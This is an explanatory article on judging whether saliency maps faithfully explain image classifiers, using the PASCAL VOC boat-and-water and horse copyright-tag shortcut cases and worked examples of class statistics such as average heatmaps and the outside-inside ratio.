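# Validating saliency explanations of vision models with example images and class statistics

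## What a saliency map shows and what there is to validate

A saliency map is an array that scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to one output of a vision model. It is also called a heatmap or an attribution map, and researchers usually show it as a coloured overlay on the image, with warm colours for high scores. An explanation method is a procedure that produces such maps from a model and an image. Engineers and doctors use the maps to find out whether a model recognises a thing by the thing itself or by a shortcut, a feature such as a watermark that predicts the label in the data but is not part of the thing.

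Papers that propose or apply an explanation method often defend it with a figure that shows a few photographs, each beside a map that highlights the regions a reader would expect. Some also show an average over the whole class with the same pattern. Such figures may be too persuasive. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation. They also note that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same model and image. If readers take every published map as a report of what the model used, at least some of those maps must mislead them.

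### From an image to a map

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, $x$, and returns a class score, $S_c(x)$, for each class $c$ it can recognise. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, but explanation methods usually start from the scores.

*Saliency Maps*, a chapter of the online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, uses a photograph of a dog with a book as an example. VGG-16, a convolutional network that distinguishes 1,000 classes, receives the photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. It gives the highest score to the class "greyhound", with a probability of 35%. An explanation method takes the network, the photograph and the class "greyhound", and returns a score for every pixel.

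The simplest method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, $R_i = \partial S_c / \partial x_i$, in one backward pass through the network. A large value means that a slight change to the pixel would change the greyhound score a lot. For the dog photograph, the gradient map marks the dog and some areas around the book.

An input can be important, in the sense most people mean, even when a slight change to it does not affect the output. For example, a unit inside a network might output $\max(0, 1 - a - b)$. Whenever $a + b$ exceeds 1, the output is zero and so is the gradient for both inputs, even though $a$ and $b$ are the reason the unit is off. The textbook chapter calls this the saturation problem.

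Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, that respond to different visual patterns. It averages the gradient over each feature map $A^k$ to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$, adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

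Here $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. Suppose there are two feature maps with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 2 and 3 gets 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 and shows up in the map. A cell with values 0.5 and 3 gets −0.35, which the method sets to zero, so the map doesn't show evidence against the class. The method then stretches the grid, 14 by 14 cells in VGG-16, over the whole image, which is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs. The blob on the dog photograph covers only the book.

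Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, distributes the class score over the pixels of the image. It works backwards through the layers, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it in proportion to their contributions. Total relevance is conserved at each step, so the pixel relevances sum to the class score, $\sum_i R_i = S_c(x)$, though practical variants satisfy this only approximately. This property lets authors report the share of a score that falls on one part of the image.

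Occlusion does not require access to the network's internals. The experimenter covers a region $r$, for instance with a grey patch, runs the altered image through the classifier, and records the drop in score, $S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\text{without } r})$, then repeats this for the other regions.

Attention rollout produces saliency maps for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass information between them according to weights called attention. The method averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to account for information that skips the layer, then multiplies the results across layers to estimate how much each patch contributed to the output. This calculation doesn't use the class score, so an image gets the same map for "greyhound" as for any other class. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for vision, reports that Chefer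 and colleagues objected that attention alone can mislead and proposed combining it with gradients.

These methods compute different quantities but all show them as a coloured overlay. A reader who sees only the overlay cannot tell whether red means sensitivity, a share of the score or a drop in the score when that region is covered.

### Three questions behind one figure

Someone who sees a photograph of a greyhound beside a saliency map that covers the dog is likely to conclude that the network recognises greyhounds by sensible features, that the method has reported those features correctly, and that other greyhound images would give similar maps. Each of these can be true while the others are false. A network may recognise horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs, in which case a good method will mark the tag. A method may trace outlines much as an edge detector does,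 so that its maps depend little on what the network has learned. Both the network and the method may work well on the four images in a figure but badly on hundreds of others.

A map that looks wrong is no easier to interpret. Grad-CAM put the relevance for "greyhound" on the book. Something in that area may really have raised the greyhound score, or the network may have used the dog, as the gradient map partly suggests, and Grad-CAM misplaced the relevance. We can't tell which from the textbook chapter, because there is no independent record of what VGG-16 used. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, cites Gilpin and colleagues for the general point that an unreasonable-looking explanation can come from an error in either the model or the explanation method, and that we can't tell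 which by visual inspection.

A good-looking map is ambiguous in the same way, because a flaw in the model and a flaw in the explanation method can cancel out. Dembinsky and colleagues consider the four combinations of a correct or flawed model with a correct or flawed explanation method, and find that a person who judges the map by its looks reaches the right conclusion in only one. For a classifier that may have learned a shortcut, the cases are roughly as follows.

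| What the model uses | Explanation method | Look of the map | Mistake of a reader who goes by looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible features | Faithful | Right | None |
| Sensible features | Unfaithful | Odd | Distrusts a sound model |
| A shortcut | Faithful | Odd | Rejects an accurate map as a failure of the method |
| A shortcut | Unfaithful | Right | Trusts a flawed model |

The table simplifies what happens in practice. An unfaithful method can also produce a pleasing map of a sound model by luck, for example by highlighting the whole dog when the network responds only to the texture of its coat. Dembinsky and colleagues regard misplaced trust in a flawed model as the more serious error, and it is also the error that a convincing figure encourages most.

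Experimenters can sometimes isolate the effect of the explanation method by holding the model's behaviour fixed. Kindermans and colleagues (2019), whose experiment *Saliency Maps* summarises, added the same constant shift to every input image and adjusted the first layer of a second network to cancel it. The two networks made the same predictions, but the explanations of those predictions differed. The difference had to come from the explanation methods, and nobody could have found it by inspecting the maps of only one network.

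### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well a saliency map reflects what the model uses, and plausibility is how reasonable the map looks to a person. Nauta and colleagues call these two properties of an explanation "correctness" and "coherence", and insist on testing them separately.

*There is More to Attention* (2025), a paper on explaining vision transformers, illustrates how different those tests are. It tests faithfulness on 5,000 random images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by inserting or removing pixels in the order of their scores and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. It tests plausibility on 1,000 images from a collection that records where volunteers pointed a mouse, as a measure of where people attend, by measuring how well the maps match those records. Only the plausibility test uses human data. If a classifier depends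 on a watermark, faithful maps should score badly on that test, because few people would point at the watermark.

Some researchers conclude that people should not be involved in the evaluation. Ancona and colleagues, cited by Nauta and colleagues, argue that user studies favour simple explanations close to what users expect over methods that follow the network more closely. But explanations are for people, and Dembinsky and colleagues, whose own review covers only automatic measures, still call human evaluation the gold standard for whether an explanation helps anyone. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A test with users can establish that a map is clear or useful, which matters because a faithful map that nobody can read is of little use. Favourable ratings don't establish that the map accurately represents the model.

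### Examples and class statistics

An example here is one image with its saliency map. It shows in detail where the relevance lies, such as on a dog's muzzle rather than its collar, but not how often the relevance lies there. If a class has 1,000 images and only one map in ten is convincing, an author still has 100 convincing maps to choose from. Cherry-picking means showing examples because they look convincing, without saying how the author chose them. An author can do this without realizing it or intending to deceive.

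The same complaint arises in genomics. *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) objects to showing one to five "successful" examples, because they reveal nothing about the typical quality of the explanations. It calls for measurements across all test samples, reported with both mean and spread, and a statement of how representative any illustrations are.

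A class statistic is a number or picture computed from the saliency maps of many images of one class. The best-known such picture is the average heatmap, the pixel-by-pixel mean of the maps. If it includes every image of the class, the result can't depend on a favourable selection, but the average no longer shows what image content the relevance fell on. If greyhounds stand on the left in half of the photographs and on the right in the other half, the average heatmap has two faint patches and looks like none of the individual maps. Just as much information can be lost when the maps are summarised as a number. If on average half of the relevance in a class falls on the dog, the maps may all divide evenly between dog and background, or they may form two groups of equal size, one with all the relevance on the dog and one with none on it. If the maps are faithful, these would be very different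 classifiers, and a few well-chosen examples would be enough to tell them apart.

The examples and the average heatmap make up for each other's weaknesses in assessing typicality, but neither helps assess faithfulness, because both come from the same maps. If Grad-CAM placed the relevance on the wrong object in every greyhound photograph, the two could agree perfectly and both be wrong about the network.

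### How often researchers evaluate by example

Nauta and colleagues reviewed how researchers evaluated explanation methods in the years when many of these methods appeared. They searched the titles of papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and collected 606 papers. Of these, 361 fitted the review and 312 introduced an explanation method. Among those 312, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% tested the method with users. Less than a quarter of the papers with user tests recruited experts in the relevant field. The share of papers relying on anecdotes alone fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

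The figures cover explanations of text and tables as well as images, and the reviewers did not read appendices, so they may have missed some evaluations. The 58% is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the papers it counts measured only one or two of the twelve properties on the review's list. Papers that measured only one often measured coherence, so many of the numbers quantified plausibility.

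A more recent survey, in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), found that 56% of its papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included user studies. Vision was the most common area of application, at 46%. The survey left out venues for human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The 56% isn't comparable with the earlier 58%, which covered quantitative evaluation of any kind.

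Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure for tests with people in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found such tests in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so they would have missed a user study that appeared only in the body of a paper, but they argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. The 128 studies also varied in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many did little more than ask participants whether they found the method explainable.

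In medical imaging, where clinicians may read the maps, evaluation is more limited. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024, of which 178 (48%) reported no validation of their explanations. Of the 193 that reported validation, 104 relied on experts or users, 10 on quantitative metrics and 74 on a mixture of approaches. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, which covers a smaller field, places five of its fourteen studies at the lowest, qualitative level of evaluation.

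The gap between plausibility checks and faithfulness tests is widest in dentistry. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 studies published between 2022 and 2026, most of which used Grad-CAM or a related method. Twenty-seven evaluated their explanations qualitatively. Fifty-six checked in some way, usually by eye, whether the highlighted area was anatomically plausible, but none tested faithfulness.

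## A worked case: boats, horses and a copyright tag

Later papers often present *Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) as the standard case of saliency maps exposing a shortcut. The study compared two image classifiers to find out how much each relied on an object's surroundings. It backed its findings with a few example maps and an average over the class, so it shows what each kind of evidence can support. It first circulated as a preprint in December 2015, when Lapuschkin still published as Sebastian Bach, the name on the layer-wise relevance propagation paper.

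Both classifiers labeled photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images with 20 object classes. A photograph can contain objects from several classes, and annotators drew a box around each one. The first model was a Fisher vector classifier. It describes an image as one long list of numbers that record how thousands of small patches differ from a set of typical patches learned in training. A linear classifier for each class then turns the list into a score. The second model was a deep convolutional network trained on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC images.

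The authors measured performance by average precision, which is 100% if a classifier ranks every image that contains the class above every image that doesn't. The network was better on most classes, but the gap was small for two. On boats, the Fisher model scored 70.88% and the network 77.20%. On horses, they scored 80.45% and 81.60%. The authors wanted to know whether such similar scores meant the two models had learned similar things.

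### Are the maps sensible?

The authors first checked that relevance propagation gave meaningful results for the Fisher model. They showed seven maps, in which relevance lay on wheels for bicycles, rail tracks for trains and tableware for dining tables. These examples show only that the maps are plausible, and by a lenient standard. The authors took relevance on rail tracks as a sign of a good map but later took relevance on water as a sign of a poor boat classifier, although neither the tracks nor the water is part of the object. Both judgements may be correct, since the first is about the explanation method and the second is about the model.

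The second check did test faithfulness. The authors altered the image features that the map ranked highest, and the classifier's score fell faster than when they altered features in random order. So, on average over many images, the Fisher maps rank regions better than chance. This doesn't establish that any particular patch of water mattered as much as its colour in the map suggests. For the deep network, the authors relied on an earlier study that ran the same kind of test on other image collections.

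They then compared the two models on two photographs of sheep. The Fisher model's relevance lay on the wool and partly on the grass, with negative relevance on a human face. The network's relevance lay along the outline of the sheep. They concluded that the network's lead on this class, 74.04% against 49.58%, came largely from its ability to model shape. The maps are consistent with that explanation, but two maps can't rule out others, such as the far larger collection of images the network had learned from.

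### Boats

The boat figure also has two photographs, which the authors call "archetypical" without saying how they chose them. Most of the relevance lies on the water below the boat in the Fisher model's maps and on the boat itself in the network's maps. If the maps are faithful, they are evidence of how the models classified these two images.

The authors computed average heatmaps to extend the claim to the whole class. The Fisher average was strongest at the bottom of the image, where they note that water usually is, and the network's was strongest in the middle, where boats usually are. They concluded that the averages corroborated the two examples. The averages do support the claim that the position of the relevance in the examples is typical. But a classifier that responded to low-lying hulls, or to quays and beaches in the foreground, could also produce a bright band at the bottom.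 The reader has to assume that the band comes from water in the other images too.

It is also unclear which images went into the average. Lapuschkin and colleagues write in the text that they averaged over all landscape-format images of boats, but in the caption they describe a random sample of 47 to 177 images for each class and model. They may have regarded the available images as a random sample of all possible ones, which would reconcile the two descriptions, but they don't explain this. The difference matters because a photograph's format affects where water and boats appear in it.

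The authors predicted from the maps that the Fisher model's performance would probably "decrease drastically" on boats out of the water, and that the network's would suffer less. They did not measure accuracy on such images. Three years later, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) tested the same two models on a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The Fisher model labelled it an aeroplane, while the network's map still had positive relevance along the outline of the wreck. These results are consistent with the prediction, but they come from a single image.

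The follow-up also contains more telling maps of several photographs, in which the Fisher model assigns negative relevance to boats in front of the water, apparently because they hide some of it. A classifier that used both the boat and the water would probably not count the boat as evidence against the class "boat". The authors attribute this reliance on water partly to the model's design. The model computes its patch statistics for the whole image and again for seven parts of it, which makes a rule such as "water texture near the bottom" easy to learn. They add that the model relies on water in almost all the boat images, but give no count.

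### The horse and the tag

The main example for horses is one photograph. The network's relevance lies on the animal, while almost all of the Fisher model's relevance lies in the bottom left corner, where a close look reveals a copyright tag. Few people would have thought to look there without the map. The benchmark had been widely used for years, and the authors believe nobody had noticed the tags.

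They then removed the tag from the photograph and computed the maps again. The Fisher map changed completely, while the network's map hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than another example would have been, because they changed only the suspected cause. However, in 2016 they reported how removing the tag affected the map, not the classifier's score. They again offered a forecast, writing that the quality of the Fisher model's predictions "will be considerably reduced" without the tag.

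In the 2019 follow-up, removing the tag stopped the Fisher model from recognising the horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow made the model classify it as a horse. These changes in the prediction don't depend on relevance propagation being reliable, so they independently confirm that the map had marked something the model used. However, they come from only a handful of hand-picked images.

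The two accounts of the tag removal differ on one point. The 2016 account describes the Fisher map as changing completely, while the 2019 account describes only the relevance in the corner as vanishing. Both could describe the same pair of maps, because if nearly all the relevance was in the corner, losing it would make the map look completely different without affecting the other pixels. A measured difference between the two maps would have been clearer than either description.

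The average horse heatmap for the Fisher model also has a bright bottom left corner, which the authors took to confirm a "systematic focus" on the tag. How systematic the focus was depends on how many horse images carry the tag, which they reported only later as about a fifth. That is enough to dominate an average heatmap. If each map has the same total relevance, tagged images put all of theirs into a corner covering 2% of the picture, and untagged images spread theirs evenly, the corner comes out more than thirteen times as bright as the rest of the average heatmap.

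The Fisher model must therefore have had other ways to recognise horses, because it reached 80% average precision on the class. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the horse maps by similarity, they found some groups that centred on horse and rider and others that centred on the hurdles of show-jumping courses. They also compared the shares of tagged and untagged horses that each model detected. The Fisher model detected a considerably larger share of the tagged horses, while the network detected about the same share of each. The network's result counts against the possibility that the Fisher model did better on tagged photographs only because the horses in them were easier to recognise.

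*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an overview of the field, cites the copyright tag as a case where an explanation can reveal a fault from a single test image. This is fair as a claim about discovery, since one odd map was enough to start the investigation. Establishing how much of the model's performance the fault affected also required counting the tags, editing images and comparing detection rates.

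### All twenty classes

The study's last piece of evidence on these models is a statistic computed for every class, so it doesn't depend on the choice of example images. This statistic, the outside-inside ratio, is the mean relevance per pixel outside the object's box divided by the mean inside it. If the maps are faithful, a higher ratio suggests that the model uses the surroundings more. The results are listed below in descending order of the Fisher model's ratio.

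| Class | Fisher model | Deep network | Class | Fisher model | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 | Bottle | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 | Cat | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Bird | 0.61 | 0.17 | TV monitor | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Sofa | 0.58 | 0.61 | Dog | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 | Person | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Potted plant | 0.55 | 0.37 | Bus | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Dining table | 0.49 | 0.50 | Motorbike | 0.25 | 0.24 |
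| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 | Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Cow | 0.38 | 0.22 | Bicycle | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Train | 0.38 | 0.41 | Car | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The boat result agrees with the examples. For the Fisher model, an average pixel outside the box carries slightly more relevance than one inside it, and this ratio of outside to inside relevance is almost four times the network's. The paper concludes more generally that the Fisher model uses more context than the network. This is true of the average over the classes, but boats, aeroplanes and birds account for about three quarters of the total difference, and the network has the higher ratio in eight of the 20 classes.

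Horses rank only eighth for the Fisher model, below potted plants and sofas. Anyone using the ratio to choose which classes to inspect would have started with boats and might never have found the copyright tag. The example was more informative than the statistic here because the tag is small and most horse images lack it, so even a strong effect nearly disappears in a class-wide number.

### Do deep networks ignore the background?

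The table in Lapuschkin and colleagues' 2016 paper doesn't support their general conclusion that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context. The network's ratio is 0.68 for chairs and 0.61 for sofas. In the follow-up, they attributed these values to cluttered indoor photographs that show chairs, sofas and tables together, from which the network learned to use features of one class as evidence for another.

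The follow-up also found a shortcut in the network itself. The authors had made photographs square by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes, this usually added strips of plain blue sky, which the network had learned to count as evidence for an aeroplane. Padding with random noise instead lowered the aeroplane score sharply, and adding sky-blue strips to photographs without aeroplanes raised it. The authors had missed the problem when they looked through the maps for all 20 classes by eye. Aeroplanes also have the lowest ratio in the table, 0.09, even though the network clearly did not ignore everything outside the object. The authors believe that the network doesn't depend mainly on the padding.

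The comparison also didn't isolate the effect of depth. The network had learned from ImageNet, which includes categories such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a type of horse), and the authors later credited that training for much of its focus on objects. Its input images were smaller and cropped at the edges, so some of the tag may have been cut off or illegible. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained a deep network to distinguish the PASCAL VOC horses from ordinary ImageNet photographs, and found maps that highlighted the copyright tag. These selected examples support the view that depth alone doesn't prevent a network from learning the tag, but they don't show how heavily this network relied on it.

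Better evidence comes from experiments that change the background and measure accuracy, since these don't require a saliency map. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut the main objects out of ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They made two versions, with backgrounds taken either from images of the same class or from images of a randomly chosen class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two. Both versions use pasted images, so the pasting itself can't explain the gap. Networks trained on all of ImageNet had gaps of 6 to 14 percentage points, while those trained only on images of the nine classes had gaps of 13 to 22 points.

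Some other results in *Noise or Signal* are less alarming than they sound. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found a background that made a classifier choose the background's class, but only by searching for the worst case. Networks trained on images with the objects removed reached 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. This shows that backgrounds contain usable information, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network depends on it that much. The ImageNet-trained networks classified only 12% to 21% of images correctly from the background alone.

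The same experiments partly support the 2016 study. Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks tend to lose less accuracy when the background changes, but also gain more from the background when it is informative. *Time for a Background Check!* (2020) reports a similar result for 32 networks. With a white patch over the object, more powerful networks classified more images from the background alone. A strong network can thus be good at using context and hard to mislead with it, which the simple contrast between "uses the object" and "uses the context" doesn't capture.

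Newer models still have this problem, and larger training sets do not reliably reduce it. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that vision transformers with advanced pretraining, such as DINOv2, had a larger background gap than standard networks trained on ImageNet alone. Masking out the background before classification reduced the gap to 2.4 points. In *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which tests models trained on images with captions, the most robust model's accuracy still fell from 91.01% with same-class backgrounds to 79.75% with random ones. That gap of about 11 points is within the range found six years earlier, although the two experiments trained their classifiers differently.

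The size of the effect depends greatly on the model and the task. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compares OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, with a classifier built from an image generator. Altering the colour or texture of the background reduced the generator-based classifier's accuracy from 91.43% to 76.76% and 72.38% respectively. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell less, from 97.52% to 92.00% and 90.10%, and was 97.14% with no background at all. OpenCLIP can evidently recognise these objects without the background, but an unusual background can still lower its accuracy. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, recognised 71% of objects on a blank background and 62% in the original photograph.

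Actions seem to be harder to separate from their settings than objects are. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested CLIP, an image-text model of the same kind as OpenCLIP, on single frames from videos that show a person performing one action against the background of another. CLIP named the person's action in 4.32% of cases and the background's in 15.07%. When the background was the set of a weather forecast, it answered "presenting weather forecast" 89.09% of the time. A single frame may not contain enough information to identify an action, which would make the setting the best available clue, so these figures probably overstate how much CLIP would rely on the background to identify an object in plain view.

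*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) criticizes accuracy tests because a drop in accuracy can reflect both reliance on the background and ordinary confusion between similar classes. If a classifier mistakes one kind of bird for another on an unfamiliar background, the cause may be the similarity between the birds. The pasted-object tests reduce this problem by keeping the object the same and using broad classes, but other benchmarks compare different photographs.

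In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang (2025) tested models' reliance on irrelevant cues by removing one image patch at a time from the input. Two models with the same architecture could differ substantially in this reliance if they were trained differently, which again suggests that the 2016 study gave too much credit to depth. For some ImageNet classes, several models relied strongly on irrelevant cues in many images. Watermarks were among the common cues.

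Using context can be reasonable, however. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) reports that suppressing the background reduces accuracy on images like those seen in training, where surroundings are often a good guide to the object. A classifier for harbour photographs might reasonably use water as evidence of a boat. The Fisher model was at fault because water alone was enough for it to predict a boat, and the boat itself hindered the prediction.

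## Turning saliency maps into class statistics

The outside-inside ratio gave little sign of the copyright tag in the horse photographs, but the average heatmap, computed from the same saliency maps, had a bright corner where the tag usually sits. Each statistic keeps only part of the information in the maps, so an author's choice of statistic determines which faults readers can notice.

In the formulas below, $R_p^{(n)}$ is the score of pixel $p$ in the map of image $n$, and $N$ is the number of images in the class.

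### The average heatmap

To compute an average heatmap, an experimenter brings all the maps to one size, decides whether to rescale their values, and takes the mean at each position:

$$\bar R_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_p^{(n)}$$

Class statistics made from saliency maps are most useful for features that appear in the same place across images. The copyright tags came from a single online collection of horse pictures and sit at the bottom or bottom left, so their relevance adds up in that area when the maps are combined.

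When photographs differ in shape, the way their maps are resized affects the average. For their 2019 average heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues stretched all the maps to the same proportions. This distorts the objects but preserves relative positions, so a corner stays in the corner, and a band of water filling the lowest fifth of a photograph lands on the same rows whether the photograph is tall or wide.

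Objects whose position varies between images are a bigger problem. In an example from Lapuschkin and colleagues, a deep network's maps placed relevance on the wheelhouse of some ships and on the sails or bow of others, but the average map was brightest in the centre of the image. The average is correct, but it shows little more than that ships tend to be in the middle of photographs. One remedy is to align the maps by object part. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) describes a method that matches each image to a similar one from an annotated gallery, transfers the part names, and then searches for a short part-based explanation that covers the model's predictions on the whole dataset.

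Rescaling the maps before averaging them changes how much each image counts. With layer-wise relevance propagation, the scores in a map add up to the class score, so images that the model scores highly count more unless the maps are rescaled. Suppose nine images have a class score of 1, with all the relevance on the object, and a tenth has a score of 20, with all of it on a tag in the corner. The corner then holds 20/29, or 69%, of the relevance in the average heatmap. If the experimenter first divides each map by its total, the corner holds 10%. The 69% is the corner's share of the summed class score, and the 10% is its average share per image. Either can be the right figure to report, but readers can't tell which one they are looking at if the caption is only "average heatmap".

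Dividing each map by the sum of its scores produces very large values when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. Stretching each map to the full colour range, as plotting software often does, avoids this but gives a map with hardly any relevance the same weight as a strong one.

Scores of opposite sign can also cancel when averaged across images. If a region scores +1 in half of the maps and −1 in the other half, its average is zero, the same as for a region the model never uses. This could happen with the Fisher vector model's boat maps, where hulls in front of the water had negative relevance and masts that crossed the horizon had positive relevance. Averaging the positive and negative scores separately distinguishes such regions from unused ones.

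### The outside-inside ratio

The outside-inside ratio compares the density of relevance on the two sides of the object's bounding box. In the form that Lapuschkin and colleagues used in 2016, it is

$$\mu = \frac{T_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{out}}}{T_{\text{in}}/n_{\text{in}}}$$

where $T_{\text{out}}$ and $T_{\text{in}}$ are the total relevance outside and inside the box, and $n_{\text{out}}$ and $n_{\text{in}}$ are the numbers of pixels there.

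If the box in a 100-pixel image covers 25 pixels and holds a total relevance of 5, the mean relevance inside it is 5/25 = 0.2 per pixel. If the other 75 pixels hold a total of 3, their mean is 3/75 = 0.04. The ratio of the outside mean to the inside mean is then 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. The surroundings still hold 3 of the 8 units of relevance, or 37.5%, so the low ratio does not mean that they hardly matter.

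The share outside depends on how much of the image the box covers. If the box covers a fraction $a$ of the image, the share is

$$s = \frac{\mu(1-a)}{\mu(1-a)+a}$$

With the ratio fixed at 0.2, a box that covers 5% of the image leaves 79% of the relevance outside, and a box that covers 80% leaves about 5% outside. Two classes with the same ratio, such as distant birds and buses that fill the frame, can therefore depend on their surroundings to very different degrees. The ratio is still useful because it has a natural reference point of 1, the value for a map that spreads its relevance evenly, whatever the size of the box. The share can be reported next to the ratio without extra work because both come from the same map and box.

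In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the definition to count only pixels with positive relevance, both inside and outside the box. Suppose that the 3 units outside the box lie on just five pixels, that the other 70 have none, and that all 25 pixels inside have positive relevance. The ratio is still 0.2 under the 2016 formula, but under the 2019 formula the outside mean is 3/5 = 0.6 and the ratio is 3. A small, intense feature such as a watermark concentrates relevance in this way, so the later definition is better at exposing one. Ratios from the two papers can't be compared without knowing which pixels each counted.

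Leaving out negative scores also prevents the ratio's denominator from becoming negative, though it can still be tiny if the object has little positive relevance. Under the 2016 formula, an object with a total of +5 in some places and −4.9 in others has a sum of 0.1 and a mean of 0.004 per pixel. With the same 0.04 outside, the ratio jumps from 0.2 to 10. If the negative part were −5.1 instead, the ratio would be −10, which has no sensible meaning. One image with a ratio of 10 among 99 with a ratio of 0.2 raises the class mean to about 0.3. The share outside is safer because with non-negative scores it always lies between 0 and 1. However, without the negative scores, the statistic no longer reflects evidence against the class, which was the strangest feature of the Fisher model's boat maps.

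Boxes also outline objects crudely. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that the box around a slim object at an angle, such as an aeroplane taking off, contains a lot of background. Relevance on the sky inside the box counts as relevance on the aeroplane, so the ratio understates how much the model uses context for such objects. A method that marked the centre of every image regardless of what the model had learned would also get a low ratio for any class whose objects are usually centred.

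### One mean for two kinds of image

A class value is normally the mean of the ratios of its images. Suppose 80 of 100 images have a ratio of 0.2 and the other 20 have a ratio of 5. The mean is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.16, which suggests that the model spreads its relevance almost evenly over object and background, even though no image has a ratio near 1. The median is 0.2, which describes the 80 images well but does not reflect the other 20.

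The order of the calculation matters too. If each map has the same total relevance and each box covers a quarter of the image, averaging the relevance inside and outside the boxes before dividing gives a ratio of 0.32. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting back gives 0.38. So the same 100 maps can produce a class value above 1 or far below it, depending on a step that researchers may leave out of the methods section. The plain mean is highest because ratios are lopsided: a map that favours the background fivefold scores 5, while one that favours the object fivefold scores 0.2, and the mean of those two is 2.6.

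The Fisher model's ratio of 1.08 for boats could have come from a mixture like this or from a class in which every image had a ratio near 1. A histogram of the ratios would show which. If there is no room for one, the share of images with a ratio above 1 (20% in this example) is more informative than the mean or the median.

### Measuring one suspected feature

A bounding box separates the object from everything else, which doesn't help someone who suspects a particular feature. Dermatologists often mark the site of a biopsy with ink, and a skin cancer classifier might learn to use the ink. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, measured how much relevance fell on it. For each photograph they took a mask $A$ of the inked pixels and computed the mean saliency on them,

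$$m_A = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p\in A} R_p,$$

and then averaged $m_A$ over the images of each class.

They used 12,563 clinical photographs in seven diagnostic classes and trained the same kind of network on three versions of the data. In the baseline version, the share of images with ink ranged from 48% for moles to 76% for actinic keratosis, a scaly patch of sun-damaged skin. The share was 66% in every class in the second version and 100% in the third. Ink could therefore help predict the diagnosis only in the baseline version. If the statistic works, mean saliency on ink should differ more between classes for the baseline model than for the other two.

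It did, apart from the catch-all class "Other", but the evidence is weak. Balancing the ink reduced the variance between classes from 0.007 to 0.003, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.33). It is also puzzling that melanoma had consistently high saliency on ink in the baseline model, since only 58% of melanoma images contained any, against 74% for basal cell carcinoma. Pfau and colleagues suggest that ink may look like dark skin pigment, but say this needs further experiments.

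Two other results make reliance on ink more credible. High saliency on ink went with higher accuracy for images of melanoma and seborrheic keratosis (a benign growth) and lower accuracy for images of other conditions, as one would expect if ink pushed the model toward those two diagnoses. In a second test, which didn't use saliency maps, the researchers blanked out everything except the ink. The baseline model kept its prediction for 52% of the images, whereas the model trained on balanced data switched to "Other" for 79%.

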